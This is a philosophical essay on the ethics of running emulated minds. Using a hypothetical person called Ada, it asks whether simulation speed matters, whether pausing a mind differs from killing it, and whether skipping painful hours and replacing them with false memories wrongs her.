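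A natural reason for thinking so is that none of the Simones could tell her life from the others. Mogensen replies that comparing two lives requires matching their moments, and that the result depends on how we match them. Thirty clock seconds into Ada's day, her kitchen clock shows 12:50 a.m. at a ratio of 100 and half a minute past midnight at a ratio of 1. If we match moments by clock time, the two days are easy to tell apart. Matching them by felt duration makes the days indistinguishable, but it assumes that felt duration is the right measure.

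Allowing any one-to-one matching avoids that assumption but leads to an absurd result. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, in one case for one second and in the other for two. Each moment t of the shorter pain can be matched with moment 2t of the longer one, and the mind could not notice any difference between the matched moments. The two pains would then count as equally bad, even though the longer one seems worse.

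This example works because the pain is continuous. Ada's states come in a definite order, so we can match step n of one run with step n of the other without relying on clock time or felt duration. At her step length, one second of pain has 10,000 steps and two seconds have 20,000, so they can't be matched one to one. Mogensen could still say that a run whose steps each take longer contains more pain. The number of steps can't be the whole measure of pain either, because halving the step length would double the number of steps but presumably not the pain.

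Some people also argue that if a mind is the kind of computation a Turing machine performs, the time it takes shouldn't affect its welfare. The mathematical model treats a computation as a sequence of states and doesn't specify how long each one lasts. Mogensen responds that this is a limitation of the model, not a fact about minds. Real thinking takes time, and critics have long objected that the Turing machine model leaves this out.

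One reply to Mogensen doesn't rely on computation. Imagine two identical brains that go through the same physical events, except that everything in one happens twice as fast, including signalling and neuron firing. According to this reply, their experiences are equally good or bad on any plausible theory. Mogensen answers that a description that omits how long the events last is incomplete in the same way as a Turing machine. He adds that he was only criticising an argument, not trying to prove that clock time matters.

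That concession is important because clock time also has a serious problem. If it is the right measure, an operator who moves Ada to a computer half as fast makes her headache twice as bad, even though she thinks, says and remembers exactly the same things. Slowing down her favourite meal by the same amount would double its value. Mogensen shows that nobody has a good account of why felt duration matters, but clock time seems an even less plausible measure for a closed simulation.

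Speed may matter less in theories that tie welfare to something other than pleasure and pain. Suppose a good life means getting what you want, and Ada wants above all to finish a novel. Finishing it satisfies the same desire whether she takes a year or a few days of clock time.

The researcher Jason Schukraft had estimated a 70% probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way. Mogensen thinks 10–30% is more plausible, and he recommends giving fast digital minds significantly less weight as well.

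An operator who can't decide whether to measure an experience by clock time or felt duration can still compare some choices. If Ada has to go through a particular painful day, running it faster means less pain by clock time and the same amount by felt duration, so it is no worse for her on either measure. The same reasoning favours running a good day slowly. But if Ada will be in pain for a whole clock day whatever the operator does, running her more slowly means less pain by felt duration and the same amount by clock time.

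### Isolation and long sentences

The invariance argument no longer applies once Ada is in contact with the outside world, and she would then have good reason to mind running much faster or slower than the people there. At a ratio of 100, a friend's weekly calls would be 700 days apart for her, and a reply that took the friend an hour would take more than four days to reach her. If she ran as slowly as the Digital Brain, at 1/65, she would live through one year while her friend aged 65 years.

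Gizmodo reports that Anders Sandberg, whose *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) examines many of these issues, has asked whether an emulated person has a right to live in real time. Such a right would matter a great deal to someone whose family was outside the simulation, or who wanted to vote, hold a job or follow the news there, but it would be pointless for someone whose friends, work and surroundings all ran at her own speed. People on early, slow hardware might need the outside world to wait for them, just as a meeting might allow extra time for someone who uses an interpreter.

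Fast minds could also harm slower people. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions kept happening at their usual intervals, but measured in digital minds' time, an ordinary human would live through an implausible number of them. If digital minds ran 100 times faster than human ones, events that used to happen every 50 years would happen every six months.

A closed simulation can be used to isolate someone deliberately. In 2013 the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered what would happen if a state uploaded a convict's mind and ran it a million times faster. The convict would serve a thousand-year sentence in under nine hours. Roache did not recommend this, and nobody knows how to build hardware that could run a human brain that fast.

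Measured by clock time, this convict has suffered less than someone held overnight in a police cell. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the case is good evidence against using the clock alone. Mogensen could reply that a thousand years in a cell might also make the convict lose all hope, forget most of life before the sentence and become a different person, and that those harms don't depend on duration as such. That is a fair point, but it also means that clock time is a very poor measure of how severe the punishment was.

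Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a four-year prison sentence for a sped-up mind should be measured by the clock or by the prisoner's experience. If the mind runs 1,000 times faster than normal, four years by the clock would feel like 4,000 years to the prisoner. If the sentence is instead four years of felt time, it would be over in about a day and a half. Felt duration seems right if the purpose is to make the punishment fit the crime. But prison also protects the public from dangerous people, and this sentence would do so for only a day and a half. The prisoner's children would barely have noticed her absence, so she would also avoid one of the worst effects of an ordinary sentence.

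### Pausing at noon

If the operator pauses Ada at noon and resumes her a year later, two consecutive steps of the simulation run a year apart, and she finishes the word she was saying. The invariance argument implies that the pause does not change her experience.

General anaesthesia is a closer comparison to pausing a mind than dreamless sleep is, because patients often feel that no time has passed, while sleepers wake with some idea of how long they slept. Sleep also differs from a pause because the brain stays active and the body ages. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient's body to around 18°C and stop the blood flow for about half an hour. The brain's electrical activity ceases, yet patients usually wake up with their memories and personalities intact. Bostrom and Shulman similarly compare an emulation's survival to regaining consciousness after a coma.

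These cases suggest that an interruption in consciousness isn't harmful in itself. Ada's case may be different, because a living body persists throughout the operation, whereas she has only a stored state. But her program may have been stopping between steps all along. If the computer needs one microsecond per step, then at a ratio of 1 it is idle for 99% of her life, and a year's pause is a longer idle period of the same kind.

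One risk does depend on when the pause begins. Mogensen mentions that consciousness might work like a screen that holds each image until the next one replaces it. If Ada's mind worked this way and the operator paused her during a headache, she might be in pain for a year and remember only an hour of it. On Salom's beach, this would mean that a version of the simulated person lingered in every row of symbols, which he calls somewhat ridiculous. Functionalists who require causal structure would agree with him, because no state produces another during a pause. An operator who wasn't sure could wait to pause Ada until she was in dreamless sleep, with almost no inconvenience.

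Even if the pause itself is harmless, Ada may be harmed because the world goes on without her. The friend who telephones on Sundays will be a year older when Ada resumes, and may have moved away, married or died. Such losses could be severe after a pause of 50 years, but they don't arise if everyone she cares about pauses with her.

Pausing a mind without its consent is a separate wrong. A doctor who anaesthetised a healthy stranger for a day would wrong him even if he slept safely and missed nothing important. Bostrom and Shulman similarly think that moving a mind from one computer to another need not be objectionable if the mind agrees. But they warn that consent isn't always enough to protect digital minds, because whoever designs a mind may be able to design it to agree. This is less of a worry for an emulation of someone who agreed to pauses before her brain was scanned.

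Ada also can't end a pause herself. While it lasts, she can't complain, hire a lawyer or remind anyone that she exists, so she depends completely on whoever can resume her. The operator's power to pause her makes her dependent even if the operator never uses it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that living at someone else's mercy is a loss of freedom even if that person is kind. An automatic timer, or a second organisation with its own copy of her and the right to resume her, would reduce the dependence without ruling out pauses.

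Finally, Ada may never be resumed, because companies fail, disks decay and people lose interest. If there is a 1% chance each year of losing her state, and she has 40 good years ahead of her, a one-year pause shortens her life by an average of about five months. After a century-long pause, she has only about a 37% chance of waking up. Her experience of being paused is the same in each case, so an operator can't use the invariance argument to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

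### When a pause becomes a death

According to the deprivation account, death is bad for someone because it takes away the good life she would otherwise have had. Thomas Nagel, who defended this view in his 1970 essay *Death*, noted that most of us don't regard a temporary suspension of life as a misfortune in itself. He thought that if people could be frozen and revived without losing any conscious life, there would be no reason to pity them in the meantime. The account therefore implies that a pause of any length takes nothing from Ada if she later lives the rest of her life and it is as good as it would have been without the pause, but that a pause she never resumes from takes all the life she had left.

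In both cases, the computer reaches the same state at noon and halts in the same way. Only later events determine whether Ada has lost an hour of the operator's time or 40 years of her own life. Similarly, whether a stabbing was a killing depends on what happens to the victim afterwards, but the fate of a stored state could remain in doubt for centuries rather than the months it usually takes for a wound to heal or kill.

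In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that death is usually bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it always involves an irreversible end to experience and identity. Computers can separate these. A pause stops experience painlessly and reversibly. Sandberg also described "partial deaths", in which someone destroys an emulation and restores it from a backup. If the operator destroyed Ada at six in the evening and restored her from a copy made the previous midnight, she would lose all memory of the 18 hours in between. Unlike a pause, that is a real loss, though far smaller than losing her whole future.

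One test for whether Ada has died is whether her loss is irreversible. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, writing about people frozen in the hope of revival, proposed that someone is dead only when nobody could recover their memory and personality from the brain, even in principle. By this test, Ada is alive until the operator overwrites the last copy of her state. Encrypting that copy and losing the key arguably wouldn't kill her, because the information would still exist. The test also applies to a question raised in BioEdge about whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of its software remain, and by Merkle's test it isn't.

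On the deprivation account, by contrast, if Ada's state is stored and never run again, she loses exactly as much as if the operator had deleted it at noon. Keeping the copy preserves her chance of a future, but the value of that chance depends on how likely anyone is to run it. An operator who stores her with no intention of resuming her has therefore done something close to killing her, even if no data is ever lost. This is more than a failure to help, because she would have gone on living if the operator hadn't stopped her. Similarly, a surgeon who anaesthetised a patient and then chose never to wake him couldn't defend himself by saying that the patient was still alive.

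A California appeal court considered a related question about a living person in 1992. Thomas Donaldson, who had learned in 1988 that he had a malignant brain tumour, sued in 1990 for the right to be frozen before it destroyed too much of his brain. He saw this as his only chance of a longer life, but the court refused. Nobody could revive a frozen person then, and nobody can now, so it was reasonable to treat the freezing as a death. If operators routinely resumed emulations after long pauses, the same reasoning would favour treating a pause as closer to anaesthesia.

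Sandberg's 2014 paper also considers emulations in very poor condition, which an imperfect scan or faulty software might produce. BioEdge quotes his argument that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it is also wrong to pull it on the emulated counterpart. He worried that this could leave us with many emulated "patients" using large amounts of resources.

If an emulated patient is in constant pain that nobody can yet treat, pausing the emulation ends the pain and keeps open the possibility of a cure, an option doctors don't have with their patients. The patient's wishes matter, because some people would rather die than wake among strangers in a century's time. Pausing also saves money. A record of all the synapses in a brain might fit on roughly thirty large hard disks, and keeping those is far cheaper than running a brain. This gives the operator a reason to pause even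 a patient whose life is bearable, and that reason has nothing to do with the patient's good.

Shulman and Bostrom expect commercial pressure to delete outdated digital minds and immediately run newer, more productive ones on the same hardware. This might result in huge numbers of mature minds with very short lives, each of which could have lived much longer. They suggest that if dying young is a serious deprivation, such minds would have an especially strong claim to the resources they need to go on living. The newer mind may be happier, but that doesn't restore the future the deleted mind lost.

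Storing the older minds instead would make it possible to honour that claim when computing became cheaper. Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose that developers preserve the states of early AI systems so that the systems could benefit later. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If a model had interests, keeping its weights would guard against an irreversible loss, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone ran the model again.

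## Whether parts of a simulated life can be left out without ethical cost

If an operator pauses Ada at noon, she still lives through her afternoon once the computer resumes. An operator might instead leave the afternoon out and start her again at six with memories of it. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that if advanced civilisations run vast numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are simulated. He also suggests that the simulators might leave out parts of someone's mental life and supply false memories of what that person would typically have experienced in the gap.

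Bostrom then offers what he calls a farfetched solution to the problem of evil, the question of why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering. He suggests that there may be no suffering in the world and that all memories of it may be illusions. He adds that you can seriously entertain this idea only while you aren't suffering.

### Painless worlds and reckless simulators

The idea that remembered suffering never happened has other problems, even for someone who is not in pain now. Suppose you remember sitting with a friend who had broken her leg. If nobody suffered and your memory is accurate, you were watching what Bostrom calls a shadow-person, someone simulated only well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing odd. But he doubts whether anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. If she was not a shadow-person, your memory is false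 too, and so are those of the ambulance crew, the surgeon and everyone else who saw her in pain. To leave out one painful hour of her life, the simulators might have to leave out hours from a dozen lives.

They would also have to know in advance which hours to leave out. That might be easy for a scheduled operation but not for a fall on the stairs. If they waited for the pain to begin and then skipped ahead, every injury would still hurt for a moment.

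False memories can also be distressing. In 2004 the psychologist Richard McNally and colleagues played recorded accounts of alien abductions to people who believed aliens had abducted them. The listeners' heart rates and sweating rose about as much as those of trauma patients reminded of real events. A world without suffering would have to leave out this distress too.

Dainton (2018), in *Natural Evil*, also uses simulation to answer the problem of evil, but he assumes the suffering is real. He discusses natural evils, such as earthquakes and childhood cancers, which no human chose. If our world is a simulation, its designers chose settings that allow these things, so they are moral evils, the results of somebody's free choices. Dainton says the designers are at fault for the disease in our world, just as the designers of the *Grand Theft Auto* games are responsible for the violence in those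 games. *The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups his proposal with older ones that blame fallen angels or the sins of the first humans.

Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil*, adds that the simulators might have been reckless, not malicious. They may not have realised that the people in their simulation would be conscious, but they must have known there was some chance of it.

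An operator can be reckless in the same way, whatever one believes about God. Dainton also suggests why someone might run a world that contains suffering. Beings who aren't omniscient may be unable to predict how a complex system will behave over a long period, especially if it contains living things, and so have to build it and watch. He cites Wolfram's work on irreducibility in support.

If he is right, simulators who want to know what would follow from a bad afternoon have to simulate it. If they skip it, they can only invent a plausible sequel. Bostrom seems to have meant something like this, since the false memories he describes are of what people would typically have experienced, not of exactly what would have happened.

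### Three ways to reach six o'clock

Suppose that in an ordinary run of the simulation, a kidney stone causes Ada severe pain from two until five, a period that takes 108 million steps to simulate. By six she is sore and tired, and she remembers all of it. The operator wants only her evening and presses a button marked "skip to six". What the button does depends on which methods are possible.

| | Hidden run | Exact jump | Plausible jump |
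|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Computes the afternoon out of sight | Finds the exact six o'clock state without the afternoon | Finds a state that could have followed from noon |
| Who has the pain | Ada | Nobody | Nobody |
| Memories at six | True | False, but they match what would have happened | False, and they may not match it |
| Who has been misled | The operator | Ada | The woman who wakes at six |
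| What is lost | Nothing | The afternoon | The afternoon, and the evening it would have led to |

If no method can find Ada's exact state at six without computing her afternoon somewhere, the button can only hide the afternoon. The program might run all 216 million steps on another machine with the display off and then load the result. Functionalists should say that Ada lived through the afternoon. Dainton (2002) says in *Innocence Lost* that simulated experiences are real experiences, and it makes no difference whether anybody watches them. Ada's memories of the afternoon are accurate. The operator is mistaken in thinking she skipped it, and so is any ethics committee that approved the button as painless.

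Irreducibility alone doesn't make a hidden run inevitable. For that, something like Krumm and Müller's sourcehood conjecture would have to be true.

An operator who doesn't know how the button works may be in the position of Crummett's reckless simulators. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the button secretly runs the afternoon. The expected amount of pain is then 18 minutes, compared with three hours in an ordinary run, so pressing the button is still much better for Ada than running the afternoon openly. But an operator who is only curious about how she would cope with a kidney stone could instead leave her in good health, with no pain, and curiosity is a poor reason to take a 10% chance of putting her through three hours of agony.

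An exact jump requires a method that finds the six o'clock state without producing an experience of the afternoon. Ada then remembers lying on the bathroom floor at three, although nobody did. Dainton argues in a 2018 article that people in a long-lasting shared simulation aren't deceived when they believe there is a table across the room. Other people who look will see it too, and the computer keeps the information about it when nobody is looking. This is a good defence of Ada's belief that her bathroom has a floor, but not of her belief that she lay on it at three, because the computer never simulated that time.

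Her false memories still lead her to true beliefs about her flat and herself. If she remembers putting her glasses on the windowsill, they are there, so nobody could discover the omission by comparing her memories with her flat. If she concludes from a memory that she copes badly with pain, she is right, because the memory shows how she would have coped.

A plausible jump is less reliable because the operator accepts any six o'clock state that could reasonably have followed from noon. The stone might pass at four instead of five. A more serious case is a decision. Suppose Ada has been wondering whether to forgive her sister for an old quarrel, and the model gives a 70% chance that she will decide this afternoon to do so. The operator draws a random number, and the woman who wakes at six remembers thinking it over and deciding not to. She will act on a decision that nobody made. Nobody deliberates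 during an exact jump either, but the resulting decision is the one Ada's deliberation would have led to.

Operators might also need several attempts to produce a consistent, plausible evening. Bostrom suggests that if simulated people noticed an error, the simulators could edit their brain states, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation in a way that avoids it. Each rerun discards time that somebody lived through. If the operator lets Ada run for ten minutes after each attempt to see whether she notices an error, 20 attempts add up to three hours and 20 minutes, more than half the afternoon that the jump was meant to skip.

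### Pain without memory and memory without pain

Deriving Ada's exact evening from noon without simulating the afternoon separates things that normally go together: having an experience, remembering it accurately, and having done what one remembers doing. Three well-known thought experiments help show how much each matters.

In "My Past or Future Operations", from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines waking in hospital, where he has come for very painful surgery. Patients have to stay conscious during the operation, but afterwards a drug makes them forget it. A nurse can't remember whether he is the patient who had a ten-hour operation yesterday or the one who will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would much prefer to learn that he had the long one yesterday, even though his life would then contain more pain.

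The forgotten operation is the reverse of an exact jump, since the patient had the pain but has no memory of it. Few people would say that forgetting the ten hours of pain makes them harmless. If pain can be bad without being remembered, there is no reason to think that a memory of pain is as bad as having had it.

Parfit's preference also explains why Ada's opinion at six is a poor measure of what the jump did for her. If the operator tells her that the pain never happened, she may only shrug, because for her it would be over either way. At noon, with the pain still ahead, she would have been desperate to avoid it. Parfit noticed that we don't have the same preference about other people's pain. Someone who learns that his mother suffered for months before she died isn't comforted by knowing that it is over. The operator is also a third party and has no reason to discount Ada's pain once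 it is past.

So leaving out the pain is a benefit even if the memory remains, though a smaller one than it might seem. The jump spares Ada three hours of agony, but the computer still runs all of the soreness at six and the week of lying awake in fear that the pain will return. If the memory were so terrible that it ruined the next ten years, the three hours might be only a small part of the harm.

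Bertrand Russell's five-minute hypothesis, from *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), is that the world came into being five minutes ago, complete with people who remember a past that never happened. Russell pointed out that this is logically possible. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* makes the same point about 15 minutes, in reply to a reader who asked whether a simulated being would remember its past after a rollback. The being would, because all its memories are part of the state that the computer restores.

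Russell's case concerns knowledge, but it also has a consequence for welfare. If an operator could work out Ada's state at 80 and ran only the last five minutes of her life, she would remember eight decades of work, friendship and illness but would have lived for only five minutes. If memories made a life good or bad, those five minutes would be worth as much as a full life, which is very hard to believe. They would also contain all the pain she remembers.

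In Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a person floats in a tank while the machine gives her any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel, without her actually doing it. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we were doing them.

Suppose that instead of having a kidney stone, Ada spends a happy afternoon writing the last chapter of her own novel.

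| | Had the experience | Has an accurate memory of it | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary afternoon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Afternoon followed by Parfit's drug | Yes | No | Yes |
| Afternoon in Nozick's machine | Yes | Only of how it felt | No |
| Exact jump | No | No | No |

An exact jump deprives Ada of the afternoon's experiences, which someone in Nozick's machine would at least have enjoyed. She still has a finished chapter, which the machine would not have produced, and every word is as she would have written it, so a reader loses nothing. It even seems natural to call the chapter hers, since her talent and plans at noon determined all of it. But she didn't do the writing, and if she is proud of having kept going when a paragraph wouldn't come right, that effort didn't happen.

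The same distinction affects an old defence of suffering. In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the theologian John Hick argued that hardship allows people to develop virtues, and that those developed through real struggle are worth more than those a person is created with. An exact jump past the kidney stone gives Ada whatever patience she would have learned from the pain. If only her character matters, the pain was unnecessary. Someone who agrees with Hick can still object that she hasn't earned her patience, but three hours of agony is a lot to suffer in order to earn it.

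### Whether omitted happiness wrongs anyone

Ada already exists at noon and has a happy afternoon ahead of her, so an operator who leaves it out isn't excused by the view, held by many philosophers, that failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. On the deprivation account of death, the omitted afternoon is a small loss of the same kind as dying.

Small losses can add up without her noticing. An operator who left out every afternoon for 40 years would take ten years from her, or more than a third of her waking life in that period if she slept eight hours a night. She would remember the missing afternoons and might say she had lived a full life. Her situation resembles that of an account owner whose trustee steals from her and forges the statements. The trustee wrongs the owner even if she never finds out.

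How much Ada loses depends on what the operator does with the saved computation. If the operator can afford to run only a fixed number of steps for her, leaving out this afternoon could allow six more hours at the end of her life, and she would lose no lived time overall. She might even gain if the operator always left out dull or painful hours and added pleasant ones, though she would then have a badly mistaken view of her life.

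An operator who cared only about pleasure and pain would simulate the good hours and skip the bad ones. Someone who also valued accurate memory or real achievement would hesitate to skip an afternoon that was merely difficult, such as one spent consoling a friend. With a kidney stone, the pain seems more important than accurate memory or achievement, since few people would choose three hours of agony just so that their memory of it would be accurate.

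### Asking Ada first

Patients routinely agree to anaesthetics, so the operator could seemingly avoid the charge of deception by asking Ada. But if the jump is exact, her consent is very strange. Suppose the operator breaks into her closed world for a minute at noon, warns her about the stone and offers to jump to six, and she gratefully accepts.

Ada's agreement to the jump is now part of the noon state. The exact six o'clock state is the one she would have reached if the computer had run every step from noon. She would have waited for the promised jump, which would never have come. The pain would have begun at two, and she would have shouted at the operator to keep the promise. The operator has kept it and nobody has suffered, but Ada wakes at six remembering three hours in which the operator seemed to betray her.

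The operator can tell the simulated woman that her afternoon was skipped, but she has to take the operator's word for it. She would have the same memories if the operator had secretly run the afternoon, and in that case she would be right to feel betrayed. Editing her state so that she remembered falling asleep at noon would solve the problem, but she would no longer be in the exact state that the ordinary afternoon leads to. That is hardly a drawback for someone who wants to avoid pain. The exact state matters to an operator who is studying her, but that is a poor reason to leave her with the memory.

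She could instead agree, perhaps before her brain is scanned, to a general policy of leaving out severe pain and never telling her when this was done. She would then have reason to wonder whether any of her worst memories were real. Some people might find this comforting, but others might stop trusting their memories of anything important, including illnesses in which somebody they loved had looked after them.

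Ada's consent to a plausible jump has to cover more than pain, because a random draw would also settle whatever she might have decided that afternoon. She could reasonably agree to this on a day when she had nothing to decide. But if she is deciding whether to forgive her sister, she may want to finish thinking first, and an operator who had asked her only about the pain would not have permission to let the draw settle that decision.

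### Whether the same woman wakes at six

On psychological accounts of identity, Ada survives if someone later has enough of her memories, intentions and character, and has them through the right kind of cause. Parfit distinguished three versions of this requirement, which accept only the normal cause, any reliable cause, or any cause at all. After an exact jump from noon to six, the woman in the simulation remembers the morning, still wants to finish the novel and has Ada's temper, because the method computed these reliably from Ada's state at noon. She is Ada on the two more permissive versions. She may not be Ada on the strictest, since the normal way to get from noon to six is to live through the afternoon.

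Ada's memories of the afternoon don't help to make her the same person she was at noon. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced the term "quasi-memory" for an apparent memory that comes from an experience somebody really had, whether or not that person was oneself. Ada's recollection of the bathroom floor isn't even a quasi-memory, because nobody had the experience. But she doesn't need it to be the same person, just as a patient doesn't need to remember an afternoon under anaesthetic to be the person who went into hospital.

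After a plausible jump, the woman also has Ada's memories of the morning and of all the years before it, so for a six-hour jump, psychological accounts imply nearly the same thing as they do for an exact one. If she has decided not to forgive her sister, she is a version of Ada who could easily have existed without the jump, since chance events in a living brain could have led to the same decision. The method also reliably preserves most of what makes her Ada, though it may get the afternoon wrong.

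This is harder to defend for longer gaps. If Ada is 30, six hours is about one part in 44,000 of her life. If the operator jumps from 30 to 50, two-fifths of the older woman's remembered life never happened. An exact jump would at least produce the 50-year-old Ada would have become, but a merely plausible one might produce a woman with a different career and different friends and children, whom the operator also had to invent. Parfit thought that what matters in survival comes in degrees, and that fits this case. The younger Ada has some reason to care what happens to that woman, but much less than she has to care what happens to herself tomorrow.

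Accounts based on physical continuity don't distinguish between the two jumps. Ada has no body outside the computer, so the nearest equivalent is the hardware, and the same machine runs at noon and at six in both cases. But this test would also count a stranger as Ada if the operator loaded the stranger's state into her machine. Another account, which requires an unbroken stream of consciousness or at least a lasting capacity for one, raises doubts about both jumps, but it raises similar doubts about pausing her.

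Bernard Williams suggested a test in *The Self and the Future* (1970). If you are told that you will be tortured tomorrow, it is no comfort to hear that your memories will change first. Ada can likewise ask at noon whether she dreads a headache that the woman will have at seven. It would be odd for her not to dread it, whichever kind of six-hour jump comes in between. Even if the afternoon is missing and her memories of it are false, the jump is better described as something that happened to Ada than as her replacement by someone else.

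### Wolfram on the point of living through time

If an operator can reach Ada's later states without her living through the time between, living through it may seem to have no purpose. Wolfram assumes that we can't always jump ahead like this, and says that this irreducibility gives time its meaning and significance. If we could always jump ahead, he says, "nothing would ever fundamentally be achieved" by living our lives. In the podcast episode *How will AI Affect Education, the Arts & Society?*, he says one of the enriching aspects of irreducibility is that you can't jump to the end and say you don't need to live all the years of your life.

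His argument makes sense if a life is a way of finding out a result. A long calculation by hand is pointless once somebody has a calculator. But nobody lives to find out what state their body will be in at death, and most of what people value happens before then. An hour of happiness at three o'clock is good even if someone could have worked out the state at six without it.

Irreducibility doesn't make an experience worthwhile, either. The afternoon with the kidney stone might be as irreducible as Rule 30 appears to be, but that wouldn't make it worth having. Predictable activities can still be worthwhile. People knit scarves from patterns even though they know how the scarves will look, and chess players want to choose their own moves even though a computer could choose better ones.

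Wolfram has a stronger case where the result is what matters. If nobody could get Ada's chapter without her writing it, her afternoon would be necessary. A shortcut would remove that reason for her to write, and she might feel less important, as a craftsman might when a factory starts making the same chairs. But her other reasons for writing would remain. Nozick's example suggests that people want to do things themselves even when they could have everything else without doing them.

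Wolfram also connects felt time with the rate at which we add to our perceptions, and says that time in effect stops for us in sleep or under anaesthesia. On this view, no time passes for Ada in either kind of jump. That supports the claim that she loses the afternoon, but she would lose it just the same if the jump were a plausible one and her brain were completely irreducible. Irreducibility would only prevent the operator from using a shortcut to find the exact evening.

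It also wouldn't guarantee that her future was open in the everyday sense. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that computational irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability. At noon, an operator might be unable to work out Ada's exact state at six but still know that she would finish the chapter.

### Whether a shortcut would lower Ada's moral status

Ada's moral status arguably depends on what she is like when the computer runs her, not on whether a shortcut to her future exists. Suppose the computer ran her on Monday, with the kidney stone, and a mathematician discovered a shortcut on Tuesday. Monday's pain wouldn't become any less bad. The mathematics behind the shortcut would already have been true on Monday, but no part of her brain would have used it. This counts against going further than Wolfram and inferring that Ada matters less if a shortcut exists,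 perhaps because her thoughts only spell out what a formula already settles.

The best reply is to treat a shortcut as evidence about Ada, without claiming that it directly lowers her status. Hashlife is fastest on repetitive patterns, and Rule 90 has a digit test because the rule is orderly. If someone found a formula that gave Ada's exact state after a million steps in a few operations, we might well wonder whether her program was as rich as a human brain. A process that simple might not have the structure that consciousness requires, and without it she would have no experiences to protect.

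The strength of this evidence depends on why the shortcut works. Repeated squaring has a shortcut for anyone who knows the prime factors of the modulus, but in an ordinary run each step depends on the one before. A similar shortcut to Ada's states would be very weak evidence about whether she feels anything when the computer runs them in order. A shortcut that worked because most of her neurons repeated one another's activity would be more worrying, though perhaps only for the repeated part.

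More ordinary predictability is no evidence against a mind. Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) describes most low-level neural activity as computationally irreducible, but argues that minds like ours are possible only because the world contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let a brain predict what will happen without simulating every detail. He thinks our concepts and language depend on them. If he is right, some reducibility is part of having a mind. Pain can also make people easier to predict. A man with his hand on a hot stove will predictably pull it away, and nobody thinks this makes his pain matter less.

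A shortcut would change what the operator can justify. Dainton's world-makers can at least say that they had no other way to learn how things would turn out. That defence isn't available to an operator who wants only Ada's evening and has an exact jump to it, but still runs the afternoon with the kidney stone.
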